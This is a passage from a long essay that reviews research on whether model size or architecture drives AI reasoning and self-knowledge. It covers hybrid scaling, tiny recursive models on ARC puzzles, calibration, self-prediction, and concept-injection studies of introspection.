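Advantages of this kind make it harder to treat size and architecture as competing explanations, because a good design may help little unless the model is large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which better algorithms add nothing until there is enough training compute. Something similar could be true of sapience, which would support the minimum-size claim, but these experiments measured only how well models predict text or molecular forces.

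### Transformers against hybrids

By 2026 the main rival to the plain transformer was the hybrid, which mixes attention layers with recurrent ones. An attention layer can look back at any earlier token, while a recurrent layer updates a fixed-size memory with each token. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a transformer, a purely recurrent network and a hybrid in which three out of four layers were recurrent. They trained each design at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, using the same data and optimiser settings.

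The exponents for the hybrid and the transformer were statistically indistinguishable. The hybrid's A, the constant for parameters, was no better than the transformer's within the margin of error, but its B, the constant for training data, was lower (83.7 against 94.9). With the shared exponent of 0.22, that difference is equivalent to about 1.8 times as many training tokens. So the hybrid's clearest advantage was learning more from the same text, rather than needing fewer parameters. *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) also found similar scaling in image models when it replaced standard attention with a kind that needs less compute.

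Merrill and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid and compared it with an existing transformer of nearly the same size and training. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after training on 49% fewer tokens. After a further stage of training, it scored higher than the transformer in every main category of tests, but slightly lower on two of the tests that the developers had held back.

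Their smaller experiments show more directly what a change of design can do. They gave models short programs that swap the values of five variables many times and then use one of the variables to look up an entry in a long list. A transformer fails to track the swaps, and a purely recurrent network can't store the whole list. The hybrid got nearly everything right, but only because its recurrent layers multiplied one term in their update rule by two, which allows a layer to swap two stored values. This change adds no parameters, but without it a hybrid's accuracy after 128 swaps fell to 57%, on a task where guessing gets 50%.

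Alibaba's Qwen team reports a similar comparison at a larger size in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). These models had 25 billion parameters but used only about 3 billion for each token, because they sent each token to a few specialised parts of the network. The hybrid averaged 53.8% on nine benchmarks and the transformer 49.9%. The team's finished model, with 125 billion parameters plus a large lookup table, roughly matched a predecessor with 397 billion while using about a ninth of the training computation. This gap is much more impressive, but it isn't due to architecture alone, since the team changed several parts of the design and the optimiser at once.

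Predicting large models' performance from small ones also requires care. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula becomes less accurate the further one extrapolates it. Merrill and colleagues' fit did fairly well, predicting an error of 2.05 for a 32-billion-parameter transformer whose actual error was 2.02. But they project an advantage of only 0.04 for the hybrid in a large training run, hardly more than the 0.03 by which that prediction was off.

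### Small models that match older large ones

Small models have improved very quickly. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures this with "capability density", which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's benchmark scores, divided by the number the model actually has. A 2-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-2.4B, released about four months after Mistral-7B, matched it with 35% of the parameters.

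Density reflects every improvement except a change in parameter count, so this doesn't prove that organisation is replacing size. The calculation assumes that the reference model saw 1 trillion training tokens, so a small model that saw 10 trillion can have a high density with the same architecture. Tsinghua University, where much of the team works, credits architecture, training algorithms and data processing together.

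Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is another likely source. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that it explains most of the fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability. Xiao and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found that distilled models usually had lower density than the models they came from. But both could be right, since a distilled model can be less dense than its parent and still be far better than it would have been without that parent. In that case, part of the small model's ability comes from a large model that somebody had to train first.

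In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, tried to separate the effect of data from that of everything else. They trained models using combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest budget, the newer text made training 12 times more efficient and the newer recipes 3.7 times. The gain from recipes wasn't purely architectural, since they also included better optimisers and learning schedules. The two gains were mostly independent.

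These models were tiny by current standards, and Patel and Han think that careful filtering of text may matter less for large ones. They also think the newer recipes shouldn't be valued by their efficiency, because their main contribution was to keep very large training runs from breaking down. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests, based on broader evidence, that most measured software progress may come from better data and a few changes that matter more at scale.

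Some abilities don't seem to follow the densing law. A model can't work out the year a student hacking contest began from general principles, so it has to store it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested language models on 1,400 factual questions like this. If facts followed the densing law, models of a given size should have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models, the measured gain was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Li concludes that reasoning skills can be compressed but facts can't.

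Li's questions favour size somewhat, because he dropped any question that a stronger benchmark model got wrong and a weaker one got right. But the result fits the measurements of two to four bits per parameter. It also gives some support to the idea that sapience needs less storage than general intelligence, if judging reasons is more like a skill than a stock of facts, which nobody has shown.

### The Bitter Lesson

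The computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that the history of AI shows general methods that make use of computation eventually winning by a large margin. In his account, researchers keep building their own knowledge into their programs because it helps in the short run. Then computing power gets cheaper, and simpler methods that can use more of it overtake those programs.

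The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that people had designed the structure of the successful networks. Image-recognition networks, for instance, have a built-in assumption that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left of the picture. The transformer is an even better example. It was an architectural discovery, and by Gundlach and colleagues' figures it contributed more than everything else they counted combined.

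This refutes a crude view that people often take from Sutton's essay, that architecture hardly matters and adding parameters is enough. As computation increased, an LSTM given the same amount as a transformer would have fallen further behind. But I don't think this refutes Sutton himself. The transformer contains very little human knowledge about language, and its great merit is that it makes good use of more computation, which is what Sutton recommends.

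Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's results on molecules are a more serious problem for Sutton's view, because the built-in knowledge, rotational symmetry, became more valuable with scale. But rotational symmetry is an exact law of physics that holds for every molecule. Nobody knows of an equally exact law about good reasoning that an engineer could build into a network.

### What prediction error misses

A model could get much better at examining its reasons without a noticeable change in its average error. Suppose one token in 10,000 comes from a passage where a writer notices a mistake and changes approach, and a new design cuts the error on those tokens from 4 to 2. Average error would fall by 0.0002, about 1/200 of the projected gap between the hybrid and the transformer. Low error isn't evidence of reflection either, since a model can correctly predict the words "wait, that's wrong" without checking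 anything.

Benchmark results are closer to what matters than prediction error is, and the two don't always match. Tay and colleagues found designs that predicted text well but did badly on language tasks after further training. The Qwen team found that models with and without a particular way of marking word order looked almost the same during initial training. Later, the models without it were much more likely to keep writing and never stop, a failure to control their own output that couldn't be seen in their prediction error.

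But most benchmarks give credit for a right answer, however the model reached it. To test sapience, researchers could give matched pairs of models a problem like the chimpanzees' two-box problem, where a clue turns out to be worthless after the model has relied on it. They could then see whether the larger model, or a recurrent one of the same size, is more likely to drop the belief that depended on the clue and keep the ones that didn't.

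## Very small AI models that reuse the same layers

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a neural network with 7 million parameters that beat a language model nearly 100,000 times its size on a test of abstract reasoning. It has only two layers but runs them hundreds of times on each puzzle. If its scores come from this repetition, they are some of the best evidence that good organisation can replace size.

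### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid of up to 30 rows and 30 columns. It gets two attempts, and every cell must be right.

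Every puzzle has a different rule, so in principle nobody can prepare for it. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that the puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children usually have before age four, such as what an object is and how to count. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of the original set, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, is harder, but at least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle. Up to ten people tried each one, so a typical person wouldn't necessarily solve them all.

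### How the Tiny Recursive Model works

The model works with three things: the puzzle *x*, a draft answer *y* and a working state *z*. Each is a set of numbers for every cell of the grid. If *f* is the two-layer network, the model repeats two updates:

z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

The arrow means the result on the right replaces the value on the left. The first update revises the working state using the puzzle, the current draft and the previous working state. The second revises the draft using the working state. One network can make both updates because only the first sum includes the puzzle, and the puzzle's presence or absence determines which update the network makes.

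In each round, the model runs this seven-step cycle three times, making 21 passes through its two layers. During training, the learning procedure then compares the draft with the right answer and adjusts the parameters. The next round starts from the current draft and working state. After 16 rounds, the model has applied the equivalent of 672 layers to the puzzle, far more than an ordinary transformer applies in its single pass.

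The network also learns to estimate whether its current draft is right. During training, this estimate determines when to move on to another puzzle, but in tests the model runs all 16 rounds.

Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that the model needs both the draft answer, *y*, and the working state, *z*. Without the working state, it would have no record of how it reached its draft, and without a separate draft, it would have to store the answer in its working state. On a set of extremely hard Sudokus, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 71.9% when the model had only one state.

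The design simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore company Sapient had released in June 2025. That model has 27 million parameters and two networks, a slow "planner" and a fast "worker", inspired by brain processes that run at different speeds. Jolicoeur-Martineau compared both with larger models:

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
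|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Network that answers directly, without the loop | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4, with extended reasoning | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

So the tiny model beat most of the large models of the time, but not the best one. The small models' scores also come from public puzzles. On hidden puzzles, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) describes a tiny model that scored 10% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and, after further training within a contest's limits, 6.67% on hidden ones. These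 drops are too small to suggest that the models had just memorised the public answers.

Increasing the network to four layers, with fewer repetitions to keep the total computation about the same, lowered accuracy on the hard Sudokus from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects overfitting, in which a network learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general rule. The training set had only 1,000 Sudokus, so the smaller network's advantage may disappear with more data.

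### Hierarchy and repetition

The brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's performance. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, replaced the model's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer scored within about 5 percentage points of the original without any tuning. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module and enlarged the fast one to compensate. Their version did about as well as the original on Sudoku and trained in under half the time.

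Repetition mattered much more. In ARC Prize's tests, a second round raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled the one-round score. But most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but given only one to answer still beat a model trained with one round by more than 15 points.

The Tiny Recursive Model shows the same pattern on ARC. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) scored the model's answers at each step of the recursion and found 38.25% accuracy after the first step and 40.5% after the last. The paper examined only one trained copy, but in that case, training with the loop seems to have produced a network whose first answer is good enough that later steps correct little.

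More rounds do help with hard Sudokus. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) found in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* that their version solved 85.1% of them with 8 rounds, 91.2% with 16 and 96.7% with 64. Hard Sudokus need many steps in sequence, while many ARC puzzles may need only a few once the model knows the rule.

### Where the model gets the rule

A person solves an ARC puzzle by studying its example pairs. The tiny models train on each pair separately, with a label that identifies the puzzle, and have to learn which transformation goes with which label. In the test, they receive only the new grid and the label, not the example pairs.

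Training on the example pairs from the test puzzles is fair because the test answers stay out of the training data. But the model then learns each rule through a long training run, which took Jolicoeur-Martineau about three days on four high-end chips for the whole set. When ARC Prize retrained the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on only those example pairs, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% with the full training set. Most of its ability therefore came from practice on those puzzles rather than from skills it had picked up on others.

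When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave the Tiny Recursive Model a blank or wrong label, its score fell from 40% to zero. They suggest the label works like a key that retrieves a stored program, which the small network then runs. If so, the model can't attempt a puzzle it has no label for.

The labels also complicate the claim about size. The training data includes about 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, made by rotating it, reflecting it or swapping its colours. Each copy has its own label, and each label has its own 512 adjustable numbers. With 960 puzzles, that comes to as many as 490 million numbers, about 70 times the network's 7 million parameters. The total is still tiny compared with DeepSeek R1, and the model uses only one label at a time. But these numbers probably hold much of what the model learned about the puzzles, and the 7 million figure leaves them out.

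The altered copies also help during testing. The model answers up to 1,000 versions of the puzzle, undoes the alterations and chooses the most common answer. Without this voting, Roye-Azar and colleagues measured an accuracy of 29.25% instead of 40%.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is even smaller, with 76,000 parameters. It starts each puzzle with a new, untrained network and learns only from that puzzle, spending about 20 minutes looking for the shortest description of the example pairs and the answer. ARC Prize (2025) reports a score of 20% on ARC-AGI-1. So a very small system with no earlier training can solve a fifth of these puzzles if it can learn while it works on each one.

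### Guessing or reasoning?

Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which could solve extremely hard Sudokus, sometimes failed on one with a single empty cell. On other very easy puzzles, it found the right answer but then kept making changes and spoiled it. It kept its answer stable only about 75% of the time.

The model had trained only on very hard puzzles, so it had little practice at leaving a nearly finished grid alone. These failures disappeared when Ren and Liu added easier versions of the training puzzles. A person who understands the rules of Sudoku wouldn't need that practice.

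Ren and Liu also tracked the error on individual hard puzzles. Averaged over many puzzles, the error fell smoothly from round to round, as if the model were gradually improving its answers. On a single puzzle, it usually dropped a little, stayed flat for many rounds and then fell suddenly to zero. In other cases the model got stuck on a wrong grid that broke few of the rules. Ren and Liu conclude that the model is guessing rather than reasoning. They raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 96.9% by improving its guesses and letting it make more of them.

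"Guessing" understates what the model does, since a random guess would almost never complete a hard Sudoku. Each attempt must already take account of many of the rules at once. People also get stuck and then suddenly see the answer, so this pattern in the model is weaker evidence against reasoning than its inability to detect that a grid is finished or to use a visible conflict to correct a wrong one.

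### The effect of training

The published models differ in several ways at once, so Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues rebuilt them in one system and varied one factor at a time. Their paper, *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (September 2026), reported that much of the variation came from optimisation.

In one task, the model is given a list of numbers and a result, and has to fill in the missing arithmetic signs. It was trained on problems with results from 0 to 101, then tested on problems with results from 102 to 201. Two versions of the model had the same architecture, size and data, and the learning procedure traced errors back through the same number of repeated steps in each. They differed only in which steps the procedure used. One version got 71.2% of the new problems right and the other got 17.9%.

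Looped models outperformed a comparison network without a loop, especially on hard Sudokus. The network without a loop solved 18.3% of the Sudokus, the rebuilt Tiny Recursive Model 87.4%, and Shakhvalieva and colleagues' own looped model 98.4%. The gap was much smaller on ARC-AGI-1, where the network without a loop scored 33.5% and the Tiny Recursive Model 44.6%. Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model, which has 13.6 million parameters, scored 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.7% on ARC-AGI-2. Increasing its number of layers from four to eight brought no consistent gain.

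In November 2026 Glass and colleagues showed that even the separate draft and working state are unnecessary. Their model has one state, in which some numbers change quickly and others slowly, and it reads the answer only from the slow ones. With the same number of parameters and the same computing power as the Tiny Recursive Model, it raised the best accuracy on the hard Sudokus from 88.3% to 92.1%. It also scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Removing the slow averaging lowered its Sudoku accuracy to 55.0%. A loop therefore seems to need some protection against rapid changes, but that protection can take several forms.

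The original training data for mazes also contained a mistake. The program that rotated each maze to make extra examples sometimes marked a different shortest path from the one the test expected. With the mistake corrected, the Tiny Recursive Model reached 94.5% at its best, up from the published 85.3%, so the published score was not the limit of the architecture.

### Large models overtake them

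The tiny models no longer score close to the best commercial language models on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial language model that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025, scored 37.6%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Large models perform well partly because they also reuse their layers, by writing out their reasoning and reading it back. Chollet and colleagues describe a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. The company Poetiq built a scaffold that makes Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and improve its answers. This raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% without changing its parameters, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to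 $31.

Gemini 3 Deep Think, a large model, was probably trained on many ARC puzzles too. ARC Prize noticed that it used the right colours for ARC's number codes, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. That training may have raised its score, but nobody knows by how much. Even so, a large language model reads the example pairs when it answers and can try a new puzzle without a special label, which the tiny models can't do.

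### From puzzles to language

A puzzle network produces its whole answer at once, and every cell can affect every other, whereas a language model writes one token at a time and can use only the text so far. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2026) adapts the Tiny Recursive Model to generate one token at a time and compares it with other designs on three simple tasks: copying a string of characters, reversing it and adding numbers.

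Every design made the same number of layer passes per prediction. The ordinary transformer used a different layer for each pass, while the looped designs reused one. The ordinary transformer got 100% of characters right in copying and reversing and 80% in addition. A simple looped transformer also got 100% in copying and reversing, but 66% in addition. The version of the Tiny Recursive Model got 10 to 12% on each task, close to chance.

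Any reasonable network should be able to copy ten characters, so failing at this looks more like a problem with training than a limit of the architecture. Rauba and colleagues say the learning curves were very sensitive to the training set-up. A looped design with two states but no inner loop also did well at addition, so the nesting may be the problem. The models were compared at equal computing power, which gave the ordinary transformer many more parameters.

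Larger looped language models have done better. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes a model with 3.5 billion parameters that can repeat a block of four layers as many times as the user chooses. More repetitions improved its answers, and hard questions benefited from more repetitions than easy ones did.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and normally run through their layers four times. They matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. But four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much arithmetic as one pass through 10 billion, so much of Ouro's large advantage over ordinary models with the same number of parameters disappears when they are compared at equal computing power.

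Ouro's developers found that their test models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter with or without looping, but the looped models were better at combining the facts they had stored. This would be expected if storing knowledge depends on the number of parameters and reasoning depends on the number of computation steps.

Loops can also be unstable, because small errors grow as the same layers repeatedly process their own output. Parcae, a design by Hayden Prairie and colleagues (2026), limits this growth by making the carried-over state decay with each pass. Its looped models beat ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters but fell short of transformers twice as large.

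Very small models can also gain from writing their steps down. Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained transformers with about a million parameters to find the most deeply nested part of a string of brackets. They tested the models on a middle range of depths left out of training. Models that wrote out their steps got 98.0% right, compared with 80.5% for those that answered directly. When dots replaced the steps, accuracy fell to about 4%, so the gain came from the content of the steps and not just the extra time. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, even the models that wrote out their steps got only 66.7% right.

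### Small specialists

Each trained copy of the Tiny Recursive Model can do only one kind of task. Jolicoeur-Martineau's best Sudoku version, which replaces attention with a simpler mechanism, scored 0% on large mazes. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their six kinds of task. They also tested Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, without any special training. It solved none of the Sudokus or mazes but scored 36.25% on ARC-AGI-1, not far below the Tiny Recursive Model's 44.6%. It can also write and answer questions.

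Some of this narrowness comes from training on one kind of puzzle at a time. A looped network of the same size might learn several kinds, but 7 million parameters are too few to store the facts that broad competence requires.

It does have one ability related to sapience, since it learns to estimate whether its own draft is right. Glass and colleagues describe how Joshua Dillon used this estimate. He ran several models on the same hard Sudokus and accepted the answer of whichever stopped first, and that answer was right 97% of the time. This self-checking is a basic kind of metacognition, in a network far smaller than any language model people use. But training rewards only a correct grid and a correct estimate of whether the grid is right, so the network never has to identify which step went wrong or why.

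## Whether larger AI models know more about themselves

A network with 7 million parameters can learn to judge whether its own Sudoku solution is correct, so some self-assessment is possible in a very small model. Language models can also try to estimate their confidence, predict their own behavior and describe their internal processes, and larger models usually sound more convincing at all three. But larger models are better at nearly everything, so a useful test has to separate what a model knows about itself from what it knows about the world.

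### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and assign each answer a probability of being right. Model A gets 90 right and assigns 90% to every answer. Model B gets only 50 right, but it assigns 100% to those 50 and 40% to the rest.

Model A has perfect calibration, meaning its stated probabilities match how often it is right. But those probabilities don't separate its ten errors from its correct answers. Model B's do, so it has perfect discrimination, even though its calibration is poor (none of the answers it gave a 40% chance were right). A common measure of calibration is the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency, which is zero for A and 20 percentage points for B. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as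 half. A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and B scores 1.

Model A needs to know only its average score. Model B needs to know something about each of its answers, which is much closer to what sapience requires, but it might only know which questions are hard for everyone.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. All were trained on the same amount of text, so this was a fairly clean test of size. Calibration on multiple-choice questions improved as the models grew, although replacing one option with "none of the above" made it worse even in the largest. The models also answered open questions and then estimated the probability that their own answers were true. Keeping only the answers a model rated above 50% raised its accuracy, and this gain increased with size even though larger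 models' answers are harder to check. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a small model had written them.

Kadavath and colleagues then trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. The largest model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, and 78% when the prompt included an article about the one in Idaho. It scored 0.86 at distinguishing new trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't. After training on trivia alone, it scored 0.93 on the same measure for arithmetic but only 0.61 for guessing the last word of a passage. Larger models were generally better at making this distinction on unfamiliar kinds of task.

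Researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text to test whether these predictions were about the model or just about the questions. On questions that only the first model got right, its average predicted chance of answering correctly was 46%, and the second model's was 41%. On questions that only the second got right, the averages were 41% for the first and 48% for the second. So each model knew something about itself, but not much. Most of what improved with size could therefore be knowledge of which questions are hard. Both models were the same size, so the comparison can't show whether the model-specific part grows with size.

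*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted tests in which monkeys and rats can decline a hard question. A model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen. If the model could sense its own confidence, it should have given the teammate the questions it was likely to get wrong. The study avoided asking models to rate their confidence, because a model can learn from its training text how to sound modest or confident.

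Many models could tell to some extent whether they knew the answer to a question. Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as subject and length, and correlated each model's decision to answer with whether it had got the question right in an earlier test. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation never exceeded 0.3. It reached nearly 0.5 in the best model when he replaced correctness with how evenly the model had spread its probability over the possible answers, a more direct sign of its uncertainty.

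Newer models did better, but they differ from older ones in training as well as size, and most of their developers don't publish parameter counts. Ackerman also found large differences between models of similar ability and suspects that post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is partly responsible. Some models rarely deferred to the teammate, even when it had a perfect record. If training makes a model reluctant to defer, the test could miss its ability to judge its own confidence.

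In a second game, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question had been wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model had to predict what it would naturally say and avoid it. A few recent models showed a slight ability to do this, but they weren't always the ones that did well at delegating. Knowing how sure one is and knowing what one would say may therefore be separate skills.

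### Predicting one's own behaviour

If a model has access to itself, it should know things about itself that a well-informed outsider doesn't. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Looking Inward*. A model asked to continue a list of animals might write "bear". The researchers instead asked what the second letter of its answer would be, so it had to work out "e" without writing the word.

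Researchers trained Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion parameters, on thousands of questions about its own behaviour, and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new kinds of task, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. More training examples didn't much improve a model's predictions about the other model.

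GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting itself. Binder and colleagues suspect that it wasn't capable enough for the task, which would suggest that size helps, though OpenAI hasn't published the model's parameter count. But capability alone wasn't enough, because before the special training, even GPT-4o predicted itself only about as well as always guessing the most common answer would.

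The researchers next changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it to answer ordinary questions more like a rival model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o received no new training on questions about itself, but its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with some layers working out the answer it would give, such as "bear", and later ones picking out the second letter. This would explain why models couldn't predict the tone of a film review they would write, since one pass through a fixed stack of layers can't compose a whole review. Self-simulation also doesn't help with every task. Llama correctly predicted whether hints or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answers 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

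Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model might predict itself best without any special access, because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. An identical twin would likewise predict you better than a stranger would. To control for this, they needed pairs of nearly identical models, such as two models of the same design trained from different random starting points.

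"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, none of which had special training in self-prediction. For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence, then asked the model which was better English. If a model could consult its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched a very similar model's, but they didn't. The match depended on how similar two models were, and being the same model added nothing.

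When models with at least 70 billion parameters were asked about grammar, their answers were more accurate than judgments based on their own probabilities, while the reverse was true of smaller models. The larger models were better at answering questions about grammar, but there was no sign that they used their own probabilities to do it.

These results don't rule out self-simulation. Someone who wants to know which film they would choose can choose one and report it. They gain reliable knowledge of their own behaviour but learn nothing about how they made the choice.

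### What should count as introspection?

In 2025, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed an undemanding definition of introspection, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause it. In their example, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly reported whether its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words, was high or low.

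Song and other co-authors replied in a separate paper, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes. When Song's group asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model usually reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and when they asked for a factual one, it usually reported a low temperature. A different model could judge the temperature just as well from the same text. They argue that introspection should require privileged access, meaning a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders don't have.

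The weaker kind of self-knowledge is still useful for sapience. A model that rereads its written reasoning and finds a mistake has corrected itself, even if any reader could have found the same mistake. But rereading fails when the written reasons aren't the real ones. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong et al., 2025) mentions a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally it combined several mechanisms, including one that responds to sums near 92. When asked how it got the answer, it fluently described steps it hadn't used, without any access to how it had done the sum.

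### Planting a concept

Researchers can test whether a model has access to its internal state or has only learned to talk as if it does by changing that state while leaving the model's text alone. A report that comes only from the text shouldn't change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used this method. Anthropic announced the work in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

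A model's activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. Lindsey recorded the activity just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for many other words to get a pattern that represents bread. He then told the model that researchers could plant thoughts in it, added the pattern to its activity and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to say yes and name the concept. It also had to notice the planted thought before writing the word, so that it couldn't get the answer by reading its own output.

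Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept. Planting concepts also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. But the ability depended on the prompt. When Lindsey simply asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the planted concept.

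Lindsey also forced Opus 4.1 to say an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to. The model normally said it was an accident. If Lindsey had planted the internal pattern for "bread" just before the forced word, the model often said it had meant to say it and gave a reason. Its answer depended on an earlier internal state, which is a sign that it had access to that state, but it made up the reason.

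The two most capable models, Opus 4 and 4.1, did best at noticing planted concepts. Among the others, more capable models weren't consistently better at it. Models with the same initial training but different later training could perform very differently, and some of them raised many false alarms. Models with only the initial training did no better than chance.

### Larger open models

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's much smaller Gemma 3. The figures below come from these two papers. The three Gemma rows show the same network after different training or editing.

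| Model | Parameters | Reports a planted concept when there is one | Reports one when there isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, initial training only | 27 billion | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3, finished assistant | 27 billion | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, assistant with refusals removed | 27 billion | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | up to 53.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | up to 31.7% | 0% |

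The initial Gemma network answers yes about as often with a planted concept as without one, so, like model A, it can't tell the two cases apart. Qwen3 does better than the larger Llama, and removing refusals from Gemma makes a bigger difference than the gap between those two. The Gemma figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because the two teams used different concepts and strengths, and Lederman and Mahowald ignored incoherent answers. Macar and colleagues found higher detection in Qwen3 than in the finished Gemma under the same prompts, but those models come from different companies and differ in far more than size.

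Lederman and Mahowald also found that the models were much better at detecting a planted concept than at identifying it. Qwen3 named the right concept at most 14% of the time. Of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If it could partly identify the planted concepts, its wrong guesses should have resembled them. It seems instead to have detected that something was wrong and then guessed a common word. This ability would be of limited use for revising one's reasons, which also requires identifying the reason at fault.

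A general tendency to agree accounts for some of Qwen3's apparent detections. At many layers, planting a concept made it just as likely to report an injected thought in a different model as in itself. Even at one of the better layers, it answered yes 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the better layers, though, it answered yes more often when asked about itself, so the tendency to agree doesn't explain all the detections.

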